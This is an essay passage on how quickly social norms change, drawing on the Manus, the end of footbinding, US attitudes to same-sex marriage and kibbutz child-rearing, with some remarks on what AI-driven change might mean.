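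Mead treated the Noise as an anomaly. But in March 1954, when she was back in New York, Schwartz and his colleague Lenora Shargo discovered that people in Pere and the neighbouring village of Bunai were again holding séances and collecting ancestors' bones to prepare for the return of the dead. The villagers had been doing this while Mead was living in Pere, and had kept it from her. In *Like Fire* (2021), Schwartz and Smith argue that many of Paliau's followers found hope of a miracle in his step-by-step programme, and they fault Mead for underrating this.

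So "without madness" is wrong. Still, the Manus corrected the mistake of 1947 quickly, because the prophecy was about the next Sunday and they could see within days that it had failed. The later cult almost never gave a date, and it lasted well over a year. Paliau ended it in Bunai in May 1954. He called the leaders of several villages together, let them argue for much of a night and then got everyone present to raise a hand against it. His reasons were political, since he feared the cult would keep him from getting a larger local council, and people may have found it hard to vote against him. But more than seven years into the New Way, the Manus could still argue in public about its direction and change it.

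### Toffler and the limit to adaptation

The journalist Alvin Toffler thought the speed of change was itself dangerous. He launched the term "future shock" in a 1965 article in the magazine Horizon, although Gioia notes in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that two educators, Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman, had used it in a talk in 1963. Travellers suffer culture shock when the cues they rely on stop working, so that yes may mean no and laughter may mean anger. Toffler thought that fast change could do this to people who had never left home, and that they would be worse off because, unlike travellers, they could not go back.

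Toffler, in *Future Shock* (1970), complained that researchers studied the direction of change and ignored its speed. The sociologist William Ogburn had already blamed social strain on some parts of society changing faster than others. Toffler added that people themselves can lag behind, which makes his theory an early version of the worry about asymmetric acceleration. He thought that every novelty demands attention and decisions and triggers a physical reaction, and that above a certain rate of change people become confused, ill or apathetic.

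Toffler found evidence of such a limit in a scale that the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe had published in 1967. They had asked about 400 people to rate how much readjustment each of 43 life events requires compared with marriage. The death of a spouse scores 100, marriage 50, losing a job 47 and Christmas 12. A person's total over a year or so was meant to predict the risk of illness. The scale suited Toffler because it counts welcome events as well as terrible ones. If both kinds raise the risk of illness, the harm must come from the amount of change.

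Later evidence gives this little support. The scores predict illness only weakly. In a study of some 2,500 American sailors that Rahe and colleagues published in 1970, the correlation between earlier life changes and later illness was about 0.12, so the scores accounted for between one and two per cent of the variation. Judith Rabkin and Elmer Struening, who reviewed the field in 1976, found correlations mostly below 0.3. Some items, such as a change in sleeping habits, may be early symptoms of an illness rather than causes. The most awkward finding for Toffler came in 1975, when Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer counted good and bad events separately. They found that distress was associated with the bad events and hardly at all with the good ones, which suggests that the kind of change matters more than the amount.

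The scale also measures upheaval in a person's life rather than in society. A widow in a village where nothing has changed for centuries scores 100, while a man who kept his job, his wife and his health throughout the compressed century could score little more than twelve points a year.

Toffler expected millions of ordinary people to collide with the future before 2000. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), a futurist's look back, says people are more adaptable than he forecast, which seems right. But this only partly eases the worry about the speed of change, because people can adapt comfortably to a norm that is bad for them. Someone who feels no shock may even have less reason to ask whether the change was good.

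### Faster than a generation

Mead also came to think that the pace of change had crossed some kind of threshold. Time's *Margaret Mead Today* describes a lecture she gave at 67, in which she said that children in the slowest-changing societies repeat their parents' lives, while children in faster-changing ones often take teachers or heroes as models. She said that technology had now removed even those models, and that the young were like the children of pioneers in a wilderness.

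The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa proposes a similar scheme in *Social Acceleration* (2005). He compares the pace of change in work and family life with the succession of generations. In early modern Europe these arrangements usually outlasted a generation, so a son could take over his father's trade and expect to hand it on. In the industrial period they changed about once a generation. A man might choose a different occupation from his father's, but he then stayed in that occupation and in one marriage for life. Since about 1970, on Rosa's account, they have changed within a generation, and people describe their job or partner as the one they have at the moment.

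The pace of change determines who has to revise their norms. When norms change about once a generation, the young can try a new one while their parents keep the old, and the new norm spreads as younger generations replace older ones. When norms change faster, adults have to unlearn what they grew up with, perhaps more than once. If Rosa is right, people in rich countries reached this stage before AI played any part, which favours the continuity claim. But change in his two main examples has not obviously sped up since 1970. The typical American worker had been with their employer for 3.5 years in 1983 and 3.9 years in 2024, and the American divorce rate has been falling since the early 1980s.

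### Speed, choice or partial change

Speed alone doesn't seem to explain the harm to the Yir Yoront, because the Manus changed faster and don't look worse off, even if Mead was much too optimistic about them. Paliau's followers rebuilt their villages and gave up their marriage system within seven years, while Sharp was describing the effects of twenty years of mission axes.

Mead would say that the Yir Yoront suffered because the change was partial. The axe changed who owned the tools but not the kinship system, which assumed the old owners. But Edward River people later successfully adapted their customs one at a time. They used to abandon a hut in which someone had died. When the government built them prefabricated houses that were too expensive to abandon, they developed a "house opening", with a feast and dances in the Torres Strait Islander style and from the old initiation ceremonies,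 after which a new family could move in. Wholesale change may be better when one old obligation uses up every new gain, as the Manus marriage exchanges did, but funeral customs seem to have been easier to change separately.

Lack of choice explains more, although everybody wanted steel. *The Revolution of the Ax* describes South American peoples who gave up their liberty rather than go without iron tools. But a woman who accepted an axe was choosing only the axe, and no Yir Yoront ever decided that the trading partnerships should end. The missionaries decided who got axes, but they seem not to have known how much depended on that decision. Among the Manus, Paliau named the institutions he wanted to abolish, and people could hear the elders object before they followed him. Colonial governments limited both peoples' choices, and two cases this different aren't enough to isolate a single cause.

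The pace of change can't account for the whole upheaval. If the mission had given the same axes, over the same twenty years, only to the older men, the trade in stone would still have withered, but women and boys would have gone on borrowing axes, and the old men would probably have kept most of their authority. Giving axes to women and boys bypassed the elders, and an AI tutor that a child consults directly does the same, however slowly it spreads. If the mission had spread those gifts over two centuries, the men's monopoly would still have ended, but no man would have gone from lending axes to borrowing them within his own lifetime, and people would have had longer to find other reasons to hold the gatherings.

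## The end of footbinding in China

Footbinding in China had lasted for most of a thousand years, and perhaps half of all Chinese women had bound feet in the nineteenth century. The custom largely ended within a generation in many places, even though nobody could gather everyone in one place and ask them to raise a hand, as Paliau could with his followers.

Binding usually began when a girl was between five and eight. Her mother or another older woman bent the four smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly in cloth. In the most severe form, the arch broke as well, leaving a foot about four inches long. The pain lasted for years. In the interviews that Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips analysed in *Economic correlates of footbinding* (2018), about a quarter of the women with bound feet said their feet had become infected.

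### Ting Hsien

The best-known figures come from Ting Hsien, a rural county about 125 miles south of Beijing, and were published by the American sociologist Sidney Gamble in 1943. The sample covered more than 500 families in 1929 (Cartwright 2017, *Foot-Binding*). Of the women born before 1890, 99 per cent had bound feet, as did 94 per cent of those born in the late 1890s, but none of the girls born after 1919 did. Since binding began some years after birth, families must have given it up between about 1905 and the mid-1920s.

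In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie quotes these survey figures as if they were shares of the whole population, falling to zero by 1919. But about half of the women and girls in the sample still had bound feet in 1929. Parents had stopped binding their daughters' feet, but many older women with bound feet were still alive.

The survey covers a single county, which became known for experiments in mass education and may not be typical. The youngest girls were under ten, and some families started binding late, so a few of these girls may have had their feet bound after the survey. It also recorded whether feet were bound but not what people thought of binding. A mother may have left her daughter's feet unbound because she thought binding was wrong, because she worried about finding her a husband, or because she needed her in the fields.

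### A custom nobody could leave alone

Many parents bound their daughters' feet without believing in the custom. The missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought it useless but felt they had to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. Mackie explains this by treating footbinding as a convention, which people follow because others do and would gladly give up if enough others gave it up too. He compares it to driving. Sweden's drivers all switched from the left side of the road to the right on the same morning in 1967, but a driver who switched alone a week earlier would have caused a crash.

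On Mackie's account, binding began at the imperial court as a way to keep the emperor's many women from being unfaithful. Families who hoped to marry a daughter upwards copied it, the families below copied them, and eventually it became a condition of respectable marriage. By then parents were in what he calls a belief trap. Those who believed that no decent man would marry a woman with natural feet could test the belief only by risking their daughter's future.

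The Manchu emperors tried to ban footbinding in the seventeenth century, but the bans failed and they gave up in 1668. Mackie thinks the crucial invention came in 1874, when missionaries founded a society for their converts. Its members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant the members' daughters had men to marry. Chinese reformers later adopted the method, and a society founded in Shanghai in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm that binding did and told people that the rest of the world didn't bind feet.

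An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a hundred families marry among themselves, and each girl's marriage prospects are scored in points. While everyone binds, a girl with bound feet has 50 points and a girl with natural feet has 20. Each family that gives up binding adds one point for girls with natural feet, since one more household will accept them. It also adds half a point for girls with bound feet, because Mackie assumes that bound feet bring more advantage as they become rarer. If all hundred families gave up binding, every girl would have 120 points, but a family that gave it up alone would lower its daughter's score from 50 points to 21.

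Now forty families make the pledge together. Their daughters have 60 points, up from 50, but a bound girl now has 70, so the other sixty families keep binding. Suppose a health campaign also adds one point a year to the value everyone places on natural feet. For nine years no other family changes. In the tenth year a family that switches gets 71 points instead of 70, and each switch makes switching more attractive to the rest, so the whole village gives up binding almost at once. Without the pledge, the same campaign would have had no visible effect for twenty-nine years.

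Anyone who counted bound feet in this village would have reported nine years of failure, although opinion was shifting all the time. Mackie therefore advises reformers to measure their progress by attitudes rather than behaviour. In this example, a member who broke the pledge in the first year would gain almost ten points, although Mackie writes that members lose any temptation to break it once the group is large enough to benefit them. Until the village tips, the group depends on members being ashamed to break a public promise.

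Real families differ in how strongly they object to binding, and villages find brides in several neighbouring places, so a real change would take some years to spread. Mackie has also seen the method work elsewhere. In 1998 he learned that villagers in Senegal, who knew nothing of his theory, had devised the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, and that nearby villages had made their own pledges after periods of deliberation.

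### National honour

In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah compares the end of footbinding with the end of duelling and of Atlantic slavery. He asks why moral objections that people had known for a long time suddenly began to have an effect in each case. He thinks the reason was honour, meaning the respect that people can claim from those whose opinion matters to them. Appiah calls a moral change a revolution if it quickly alters what people do and not only how they feel.

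On Appiah's account, the honour at stake in China was national. Educated men who had mostly compared China with its own past began to care how it looked to foreign powers. The reformer Kang Youwei told the throne that China had become a joke to foreigners, who ridiculed footbinding above all. Mackie's description of the campaign also has reformers regularly warning that China was losing face, which supports Appiah.

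This is good evidence about the reformers, but most Chinese families were farmers who never wrote to the throne. *The end of footbinding in Chinese* (2022), a blogger's summary of Appiah's chapter, suggests how the change could have reached them. Bound feet came to look old-fashioned, and women who had them became less desirable as wives. A farmer's wife who noticed that the best families in the market town now wanted brides with natural feet would have had a reason to stop binding her daughter's feet, even if she had no view about China's reputation. In that case, honour changed the minds of the first families, and other families followed because of the marriage convention Mackie describes.

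### Girls' hands

The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates think both men overlook the girls' work. Their book *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) draws on some 1,800 interviews with elderly women in Chinese villages. They argue that binding kept young girls sitting still at work that earned money, such as spinning and weaving, and that the practice died out when cheap factory goods made this work worthless.

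Spinning and weaving could be worth a lot. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) describes a Ms Wang, born in Hubei in 1926, whose uncle bound her feet when she was about eight. She spun hemp and wove it into grain bags, and one bag sold for enough to buy ten days' rice for a family of eight.

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested the connection using interviews with more than 7,000 women from twelve inland provinces. Among girls of similar age, wealth and county, those who did handwork for sale had about 1.6 times the odds of having bound feet. The result held up in Sichuan, but in the other eleven provinces it narrowly failed a stricter check that repeated the analysis on 10,000 random resamplings of the data. Two-thirds of the women who answered the question had heard as girls that the government prohibited binding, but this made no difference to whether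 they had bound feet.

Their figures also pose a problem for the economic account. In the eleven provinces, the odds of binding fell by about a quarter with each later year of birth, even among girls who did the same kinds of work. So something besides the number of girls doing handwork was changing. It may have been pay, which the researchers did not ask about, or opinion, or both.

The interviews count against the belief that a girl needed bound feet to marry. About 99 per cent of the women had married, although only 66 per cent of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. Outside Sichuan, bound girls were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household. This damages Mackie's account less than it seems to, because a convention requires only that parents expect an unbound daughter to have trouble marrying. Many of these women also married when binding was already disappearing,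 so their marriages are weak evidence of an unbound girl's chances in 1890, when nearly everyone had bound feet.

A more serious problem is that hardly any of the village women Gates interviewed remembered hearing campaigners against footbinding. Mackie replies that the elite's example may have reached the villages indirectly, and that the two accounts complement each other. He adds that the custom had been spreading before the campaigns because growing prosperity meant more families could afford to bind. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (2023) likewise includes both motives: competition in the marriage market encouraged binding, while a higher cost of losing women's labour discouraged it.

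We can't tell from how suddenly footbinding ended whether pledges or the falling value of girls' handwork ended it. In the village of a hundred families, if a bound girl's handwork lost one point of value a year and there were no health campaign, the other families would still keep binding for nine years and stop in the tenth. For the inland countryside, the evidence seems better for handwork than for pledges. On the coast, mills, bans and campaigns all arrived at about the same time, and nobody has the surveys needed to separate their effects.

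### How long people had been arguing

Criticism of footbinding began centuries before the practice ended. In the thirteenth century the scholar Che Ruoshui wrote that small girls who had done nothing wrong were suffering endless pain, and that he didn't know what use the binding was. The poet Yuan Mei opposed it in the eighteenth century, and influential scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth. By 1835 a missionary journal was calling bound feet a "hideous deformity", in a passage World History Commons reprints in *Missionary Journal, Foot Binding 1*. The passage was in English, so few Chinese parents can have read it.

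Organised opposition to footbinding began with the pledge of 1874. About thirty years of argument followed before the practice began to collapse in Ting Hsien, and the collapse took about another twenty. Reform-minded Chinese women once agreed that the country could give up the custom only gradually. They were wrong about how people would behave, but educated opinion had changed gradually.

The villages seem to have had much less of this preparation. Some families argued about footbinding. Ms Xu, born in Sichuan in 1915, was six when her mother and grandmother began binding her feet so that she would find a mother-in-law. Her father was so angry at them for crippling her that he beat her mother. Ms Xu resisted until she was fifteen, when her mother gave up.

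Parents could also judge this change unusually easily. They could see the harm of binding within days, and they could already see how women with natural feet fared later in life, because Manchu women, Hakka women and many poor women had never bound theirs. A quick change was therefore much less risky than it would be for a norm that nobody had lived under, such as letting children grow up with AI companions.

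As with Paliau's reforms, how fast the change seems depends on when we start counting. Someone who saw only the twenty years when conduct changed rapidly would wrongly call the end of footbinding hasty. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) expect ideas about who or what counts as a person to change greatly in a fairly short time as AI agents spread through the economy. One of their precedents is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017 after more than a hundred years of struggle. A legislature that settled the rights of digital beings in a month would do so without a comparable period of struggle first.

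Tipping does not require preparation either. An AI system that told every family in the example what the others privately thought might have helped them organise a bigger pledge and end binding years earlier. But a family near the threshold would respond to how many others had switched, even if none of them had thought about it for more than a week.

### The women already bound

The change came too late for women whose feet were already small. *Bound Feet, Young Hands* explains that the most severe binding destroyed the structure of the foot, so women who had to remove their bindings found it painful or even impossible to walk. Some authorities fined women anyway. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips report that many rural women unbound their feet to avoid a fine and bound them again when the danger had passed. Women with milder binding could recover more easily, and Ms Wang unbound her feet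 after the revolution to work in the fields.

Footbinding declined fastest in Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. The share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920, according to the blog post *What led to the demise of foot binding*. Cohort replacement is too slow to explain this, so most of the fall must have come from grown women taking off their bindings. According to the post, the early campaigns had protected daughters from binding but had not persuaded bound women to unbind. The colonial government gradually outlawed the practice between 1911 and 1915, so many of the women who did unbind probably had little choice.

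The pledges could also harm girls whose feet were already bound. A girl whose mother bound her feet in 1900 might reach marriageable age just as the families around her were promising that their sons would not marry her. It is unclear how often this happened in China, where nearly all women married. But Mackie cites a village in Sudan that switched around 1969 from infibulation, the most severe form of genital cutting, to a less severe one. The anthropologist Janice Boddy found a group of infibulated women there who had remained single while their younger sisters and cousins married.

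A slower change would have given women with bound feet more time to find husbands among families who kept to the old custom, but more girls would have had their feet bound in the meantime. A kinder pledge would have committed members to accept brides with natural feet without requiring them to refuse brides with bound feet. It would have done less to guarantee members' own daughters a husband, but it would not have punished young women for a decision their mothers made when the girls were six.

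## Same-sex marriage in the United States

Pollsters have asked Americans about same-sex marriage since 1988, and in that time support has grown from a small minority to a majority. These direct polls, which don't exist for footbinding, make same-sex marriage the best case for measuring how quickly living adults revise a moral view.

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, an academic survey of American adults. The share who agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry rose from 11.6 per cent in 1988 to 39 per cent in 2008 and 59.2 per cent in 2016. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared this change with changes in 482 other attitudes that the survey had tracked for at least ten years. The median attitude moved by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, and 95 per cent moved by less than one point. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points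 a year. No other attitude moved as far in total, although views on interracial marriage would have if Rosenfeld had left out neutral answers. Even at this pace, support took 28 years to grow from about one adult in nine to three in five.

Gallup's polls (2026) start later but run to the present. When Gallup asked whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, 27 per cent said yes in 1996, 40 per cent in 2008, 53 per cent in 2011, 60 per cent in May 2015 and 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Support then fell to 69 per cent in 2024, 68 per cent in 2025 and 65 per cent in May 2026. The latest poll has a margin of error of four points, so the six-point fall since 2023 is only just larger than chance could produce between two such polls, but support has fallen three years in a row.

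The exact level of support depends on what else pollsters ask. In May 2004, when other questions about gay rights came first, 42 per cent supported same-sex marriage. In four polls that year without those questions, between 32 and 36 per cent did. A change in the questionnaire can therefore be mistaken for several years of change in moral views.

### Replacement or changed minds

The average view can change through cohort replacement or because people born at the same time answer differently from before. A rough calculation shows that replacement was not enough here. Suppose 55 per cent of the adults of 2022 had already been adults in 1996, that support among them had stayed at 27 per cent, and that every younger adult was in favour. National support would then have been 0.55 × 27 + 0.45 × 100, or about 60 per cent. In fact it was 71 per cent, and far from every younger adult was in favour.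 (The people who died in between were mostly old, so the survivors probably started a little above 27 per cent, but this adds only a few points.)

Sociologists usually split such a change with a method devised by Glen Firebaugh. They fit a linear equation that predicts people's answers from survey year and birth year. Multiplying the slope for survey year by the length of the period gives the change within cohorts, and multiplying the slope for birth year by the rise in average birth year gives the change due to cohort replacement.

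Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this method to an older General Social Survey question, which asks whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018. Between 2002 and 2018, change within cohorts contributed 21.0 points, about 1.3 a year, and replacement contributed 8.2 points, about 0.5 a year. These add up to slightly more than the actual rise of about 27 points because straight lines fit the data only roughly. At that rate, replacement alone would have taken about fifty years to produce the rise that occurred in those sixteen years.

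Over the whole period, Kranjac and Wagmiller attribute 58 per cent of the rise to change within cohorts and 37 per cent to replacement. Dawn Baunach had earlier found much the same for marriage itself between 1988 and 2006, with replacement explaining about a third. The method can't separate the effects of growing older from the effects of events, because people age over the same years in which the events happen.

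Overall support barely changed in the years before 1991 because two trends nearly cancelled out. Cohort replacement added 4.8 points as younger, more accepting people reached adulthood, while change within cohorts subtracted 4.6 points as people who were already adults became less accepting. Support began to climb when those adults stopped becoming less accepting.

### How settled adults usually are

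Adults rarely revise their views this much. Kiley and Vaisey's *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020) tries to separate lasting changes from passing moods and careless answers, using General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014 that interviewed the same people three times at two-year intervals. If people really change their minds, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If each person has a settled view and sometimes strays from it, the first two answers should predict the third equally well.

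One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all those changes had been noise, about half, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is therefore a difference of about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample. Most of the 183 questions showed no more change than this, and on about 40 per cent of the 183, Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change.

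Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated their analysis with a different statistical method in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*. They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. A model of settled views fitted better in 71 per cent of them and a model of lasting change in 16 per cent, while the rest were unclear.

Gay rights were the striking exception in the first study. All six questions about them showed lasting change, especially the one on marriage. Support for legal marijuana was also growing, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that adults reconsidered gay rights because the issue was so prominent for so long, and note that only a few issues can be that prominent at once.

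The panels cover years in which most Americans bought a smartphone and many lost a job, yet few of their measured attitudes moved. This supports the speed argument in one way, because it suggests that fast technology could leave adults' values far behind, as in the compressed decade. It also counts against Hanson's assumption that values follow capacity closely. But it weakens the speed argument in another way, because if adults seldom change their minds, AI may also have trouble changing human values within a few years. The panels don't test whether an AI that argues with people one at a time would do better.

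The results probably understate change somewhat. If everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, the 2020 method counts none of it as individual updating. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which uses six much longer panels, argues that adults can still change after major life transitions. Four years is a short time to observe transitions such as having a child or leaving a church.

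### What filled the years

In 1991, 77 per cent of Americans told the General Social Survey that gay sex was "always wrong". By then AIDS had been killing gay men for a decade. Rosenfeld describes how the epidemic showed them why marriage rights mattered, because a man who couldn't marry his partner could be left without health cover, the right to visit him in hospital or the right to inherit. Many came out to organise and raise money. Public hostility didn't ease during the 1980s, so if the epidemic changed the majority's views, it did so after a long delay.

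The first big shift came between 1991 and 1993, when the share answering "always wrong" fell by 11 percentage points. Rosenfeld thinks Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign helped, because Clinton was the most powerful ally the movement had ever had, at least in his promises. As president, he signed a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages.

Years of argument in courts and elections followed. In 2004, Massachusetts became the first state to let same-sex couples marry. By 2008 only Connecticut had joined it, and supporters had lost nearly three dozen state referendums in a row. Some scholars thought pushing for marriage was likely to backfire. In June 2015, the Supreme Court required every state to allow same-sex marriage.

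Personal contact seems to have mattered more than the law. *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) followed 1,378 people interviewed in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Between consecutive interviews, 16 to 29 per cent changed their answer, mostly towards support, though some of that must be the noise that Kiley and Vaisey describe. People who came to know of a gay friend or relative became about 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. Becoming less religious or better educated was also associated with growing support, but contact explained more of the overall rise than either did.

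Lee and Mutz found that contact with gay people increased support for same-sex marriage, even after they tested whether gay people were more likely to come out to friends who had already become more accepting. But contact, religion and education together explain only about 4 of the 13 points by which support rose in their panel. Argument, television and the example of politicians could account for much of the rest.

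Legalising same-sex marriage state by state seems to have affected public opinion less than we might expect. Lee and Mutz found no sign that people moved towards support because their own state had recently legalised it, although other researchers have found that residents of such states became more accepting. National polls showed no clear change after the Supreme Court's ruling either. Gallup found 60 per cent support the month before the ruling, 58 per cent two weeks after it and 61 per cent the following spring.

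Hanson's view that argument is a relatively weak source of value change fits this case reasonably well. A father who stopped objecting after his daughter came out may never have heard a new argument. But this is also a good example of people correcting a norm through experience. That experience came slowly because millions of people had to decide one by one to tell their families, and faster computers would not have sped this up much. According to a Pew survey that Lee and Mutz cite, 61 per cent of Americans knew someone gay or lesbian in 1993 and 87 per cent did in 2013.

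### The children of the first marriages

Opponents predicted that same-sex marriage would harm children and weaken marriage in general. These predictions would take many years to test. A child born in 2005 to one of the first same-sex couples to marry in Massachusetts was six when Gallup first found majority support and ten when the Supreme Court ruled, so nobody yet knew how such children would fare as adults.

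Most of the available studies of children whose same-sex parents had been unable to marry found that they did about as well as other children, but many of the samples were small and made up of volunteers. A much-cited 2012 study by the sociologist Mark Regnerus reported worse outcomes for adults who said a parent had once had a same-sex relationship. However, many of these adults had lived through their parents' separation, and very few had spent their whole childhood with a same-sex couple, so the study provided little evidence about children whom such couples raise from birth.

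Better evidence came after the decision. In 2020 Deni Mazrekaj and colleagues published an analysis of Dutch records covering nearly 3,000 children raised by same-sex couples from birth. These children did somewhat better at school than others, probably in large part because their parents were better off. In 2024 the research organisation RAND reviewed twenty years of studies and found no good evidence that legal same-sex marriage had harmed children or discouraged different-sex couples from marrying. A child born to one of the first married couples in 2005 is now 21, so evidence about how these children run their own families is still years away.

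Americans therefore changed their minds before the results were known, and so far the change seems to have gone well. This counts a little against the speed argument. But, as with footbinding, people could already see the harm the old norm did, which made a quick change less risky.

### The fall since 2022 and a failed forecast

Most of the recent decline has come from Republicans. According to Gallup's analysis, *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), their support fell from 55 per cent in 2022 to 37 per cent in 2026, while support among Democrats stayed at 87 per cent. The Republican decline averaged 4.5 points a year, more than twice as fast as national support rose over the long run. These figures are less certain because polls of a single party use small samples. Some supporters of same-sex marriage may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, but that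 alone would not have lowered national support.

Lee and Mutz found that Republicans moved towards support faster than Democrats between 2008 and 2016. Some of the people who changed most may therefore have changed back. If so, they changed their answer for a few years without acquiring a lasting new value. Panels that cover only four years are too short to distinguish a temporary change from a lasting one. The law has been steadier than opinion. In 2025, the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to its 2015 ruling, according to the Axios report *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026).

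The General Social Survey also shows a fall in the share of Americans who say same-sex relations are not wrong. The share rose from 42 per cent in 2010 to 62 per cent in 2021, but was 54.7 per cent in 2024. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, to predict the 2024 figure. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent, with a 90 per cent chance that the figure would lie between 66 and 72.

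Extending a straight line from 2010 to 2021 by three years gives between 67 and 68 per cent, which is about as inaccurate as the model's forecast. The example prompt that Ghenis prints also stops at 2021. But the 2022 figure of 61 per cent, the first hint that the rise had stalled, came out before the model's training data ended.

Some of the fall may come from a change in method, since the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to mainly web questionnaires after 2020, and people may answer more frankly online. But according to Ghenis, the survey used the same method in 2022 and 2024, and six of the seven points were lost between those two years. Acceptance fell in every age group, including by ten points among people under thirty, so cohort replacement can't explain the decline. Support for legal abortion rose over the same years, so it is hard to describe the decline as a pause in a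 single liberal trend.

Ghenis suggests that AI developers could use these forecasts to decide which values to give their systems, so that the systems do not stay tied to current opinion. He treats the fall in acceptance as probably short-term noise around a long rise. He may be right, since acceptance is still far above its 1990 level. But anyone who dismisses each fall as noise will be slow to notice when a trend has ended. A developer who had trained a system in 2021 on the values expected for 2024 would have been off by 14 points. Even an accurate forecast would only have predicted what most people were going to think. In 1973, an accurate forecast for 1991 would have been that about three-quarters of Americans would call gay sex always wrong.

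## Communal child-rearing in the kibbutz

John Stuart Mill thought that somebody has to live a way of life to find out whether it is good, and not just whether people will come to approve of it. In a passage of *On Liberty* (1859) that Lee (2003) reprints in *Experiments in Living*, he called for "different experiments of living", provided they did not injure others. He asked that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically" by anyone who thinks fit to try them. Where custom decides how people live, he wrote, they lack one of the main ingredients of happiness and the chief ingredient of progress.

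The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) argues in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* that people test a conception of the good by living according to it and seeing whether it helps them make sense of their lives, especially when something goes wrong. Her model case is Mill himself, as Schliesser (2024) points out in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*. Mill's father started him on Greek at three and raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who held that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. At twenty Mill fell into a depression that Bentham's theory could not explain or help him overcome. Poetry helped him recover, and he came to think that some pleasures are higher than others.

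The evidence against Mill's upbringing took seventeen years to appear. In 1809, when Mill was three, a shrewd critic might have guessed that it would go badly, but nobody could have observed it yet. The evidence also came from a single life, and an overworked young man with a domineering father might have broken down under any philosophy. A better test would compare many children raised one way with others raised differently. The Israeli kibbutz came close to providing one, although its children had not chosen to take part either.

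### The children's houses

A kibbutz is a cooperative community, typically of 400 to 900 people, whose members work for the common economy and receive housing, food and schooling from it. The founders were young socialists, mostly from Eastern Europe. According to Fogiel-Bijaoui, they had a system of communal child care by 1914.

The founders had practical reasons for raising children communally as well as ideals. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) describes settlements in remote and dangerous places where the children got the only brick building and enough to eat, while the adults lived in tents on rations. The founders also wanted to free women from child care, weaken the authority of fathers and bring up people who would put the group first. According to Peled's *Bringing the Children Home*, the system was meant to spare mothers any conflict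 between children and work. Kibbutz educators later also argued from psychoanalysis that children who slept away from their parents would escape the conflicts of the Oedipus complex.

In the strictest period, before the 1940s, two or three caregivers looked after a group of twelve to eighteen children, fed the babies on a rigid schedule and restricted parents' visits. Later, the groups became smaller and the rules were relaxed. Parents spent the late afternoon and evening with their children, then took them back to the children's house and put them to bed. Overnight, two watchwomen were responsible for every child under twelve in the kibbutz. They made rounds and listened over intercoms, and the pair changed each week. Many societies share the care of small children among several adults, but a survey of 183 societies found none in which infants slept away from their parents.

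Some members had doubts by the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had always let children sleep at home. Others began to switch in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1994 only three of the 260 kibbutzim still had communal sleeping. The last was Baram, on the Lebanese border, where members voted 134 to 27 to give it up, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*.

### How the infants fared

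The Strange Situation is a procedure psychologists use to study attachment, the bond that leads a small child to seek comfort from a particular adult. The mother leaves the infant twice, for three minutes each time, and observers watch how the infant reacts when she returns. A securely attached infant may be upset but soon calms down. An insecurely attached one may avoid her, or cling to her while resisting her.

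Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, compared two groups of infants, 48 in total, aged 14 to 22 months. All spent the day in infants' houses, but 23 also slept there while 25 slept at home. The researchers could not randomly assign where the infants slept, so they checked whether the groups differed in other ways. They found no difference in the infants' temperament, the quality of daytime care or how mothers played with their children. Mothers whose infants slept at home went away more often, but this didn't explain the results.

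Of the infants who slept at home, 80 per cent were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 48 per cent of those who slept communally. Adding a category for infants with no consistent way of coping lowered the figures to 60 and 26 per cent. The study included so few infants that the true gap between the first two figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 58 percentage points. However, an earlier study also found a low rate of secure attachment among 85 communally sleeping infants, at 59 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for infants in city day care. Sagi and colleagues suggest that a mother who responds by day but is out of reach at night seems unreliable to an infant. The infants in their communal group cried about ten times a week.

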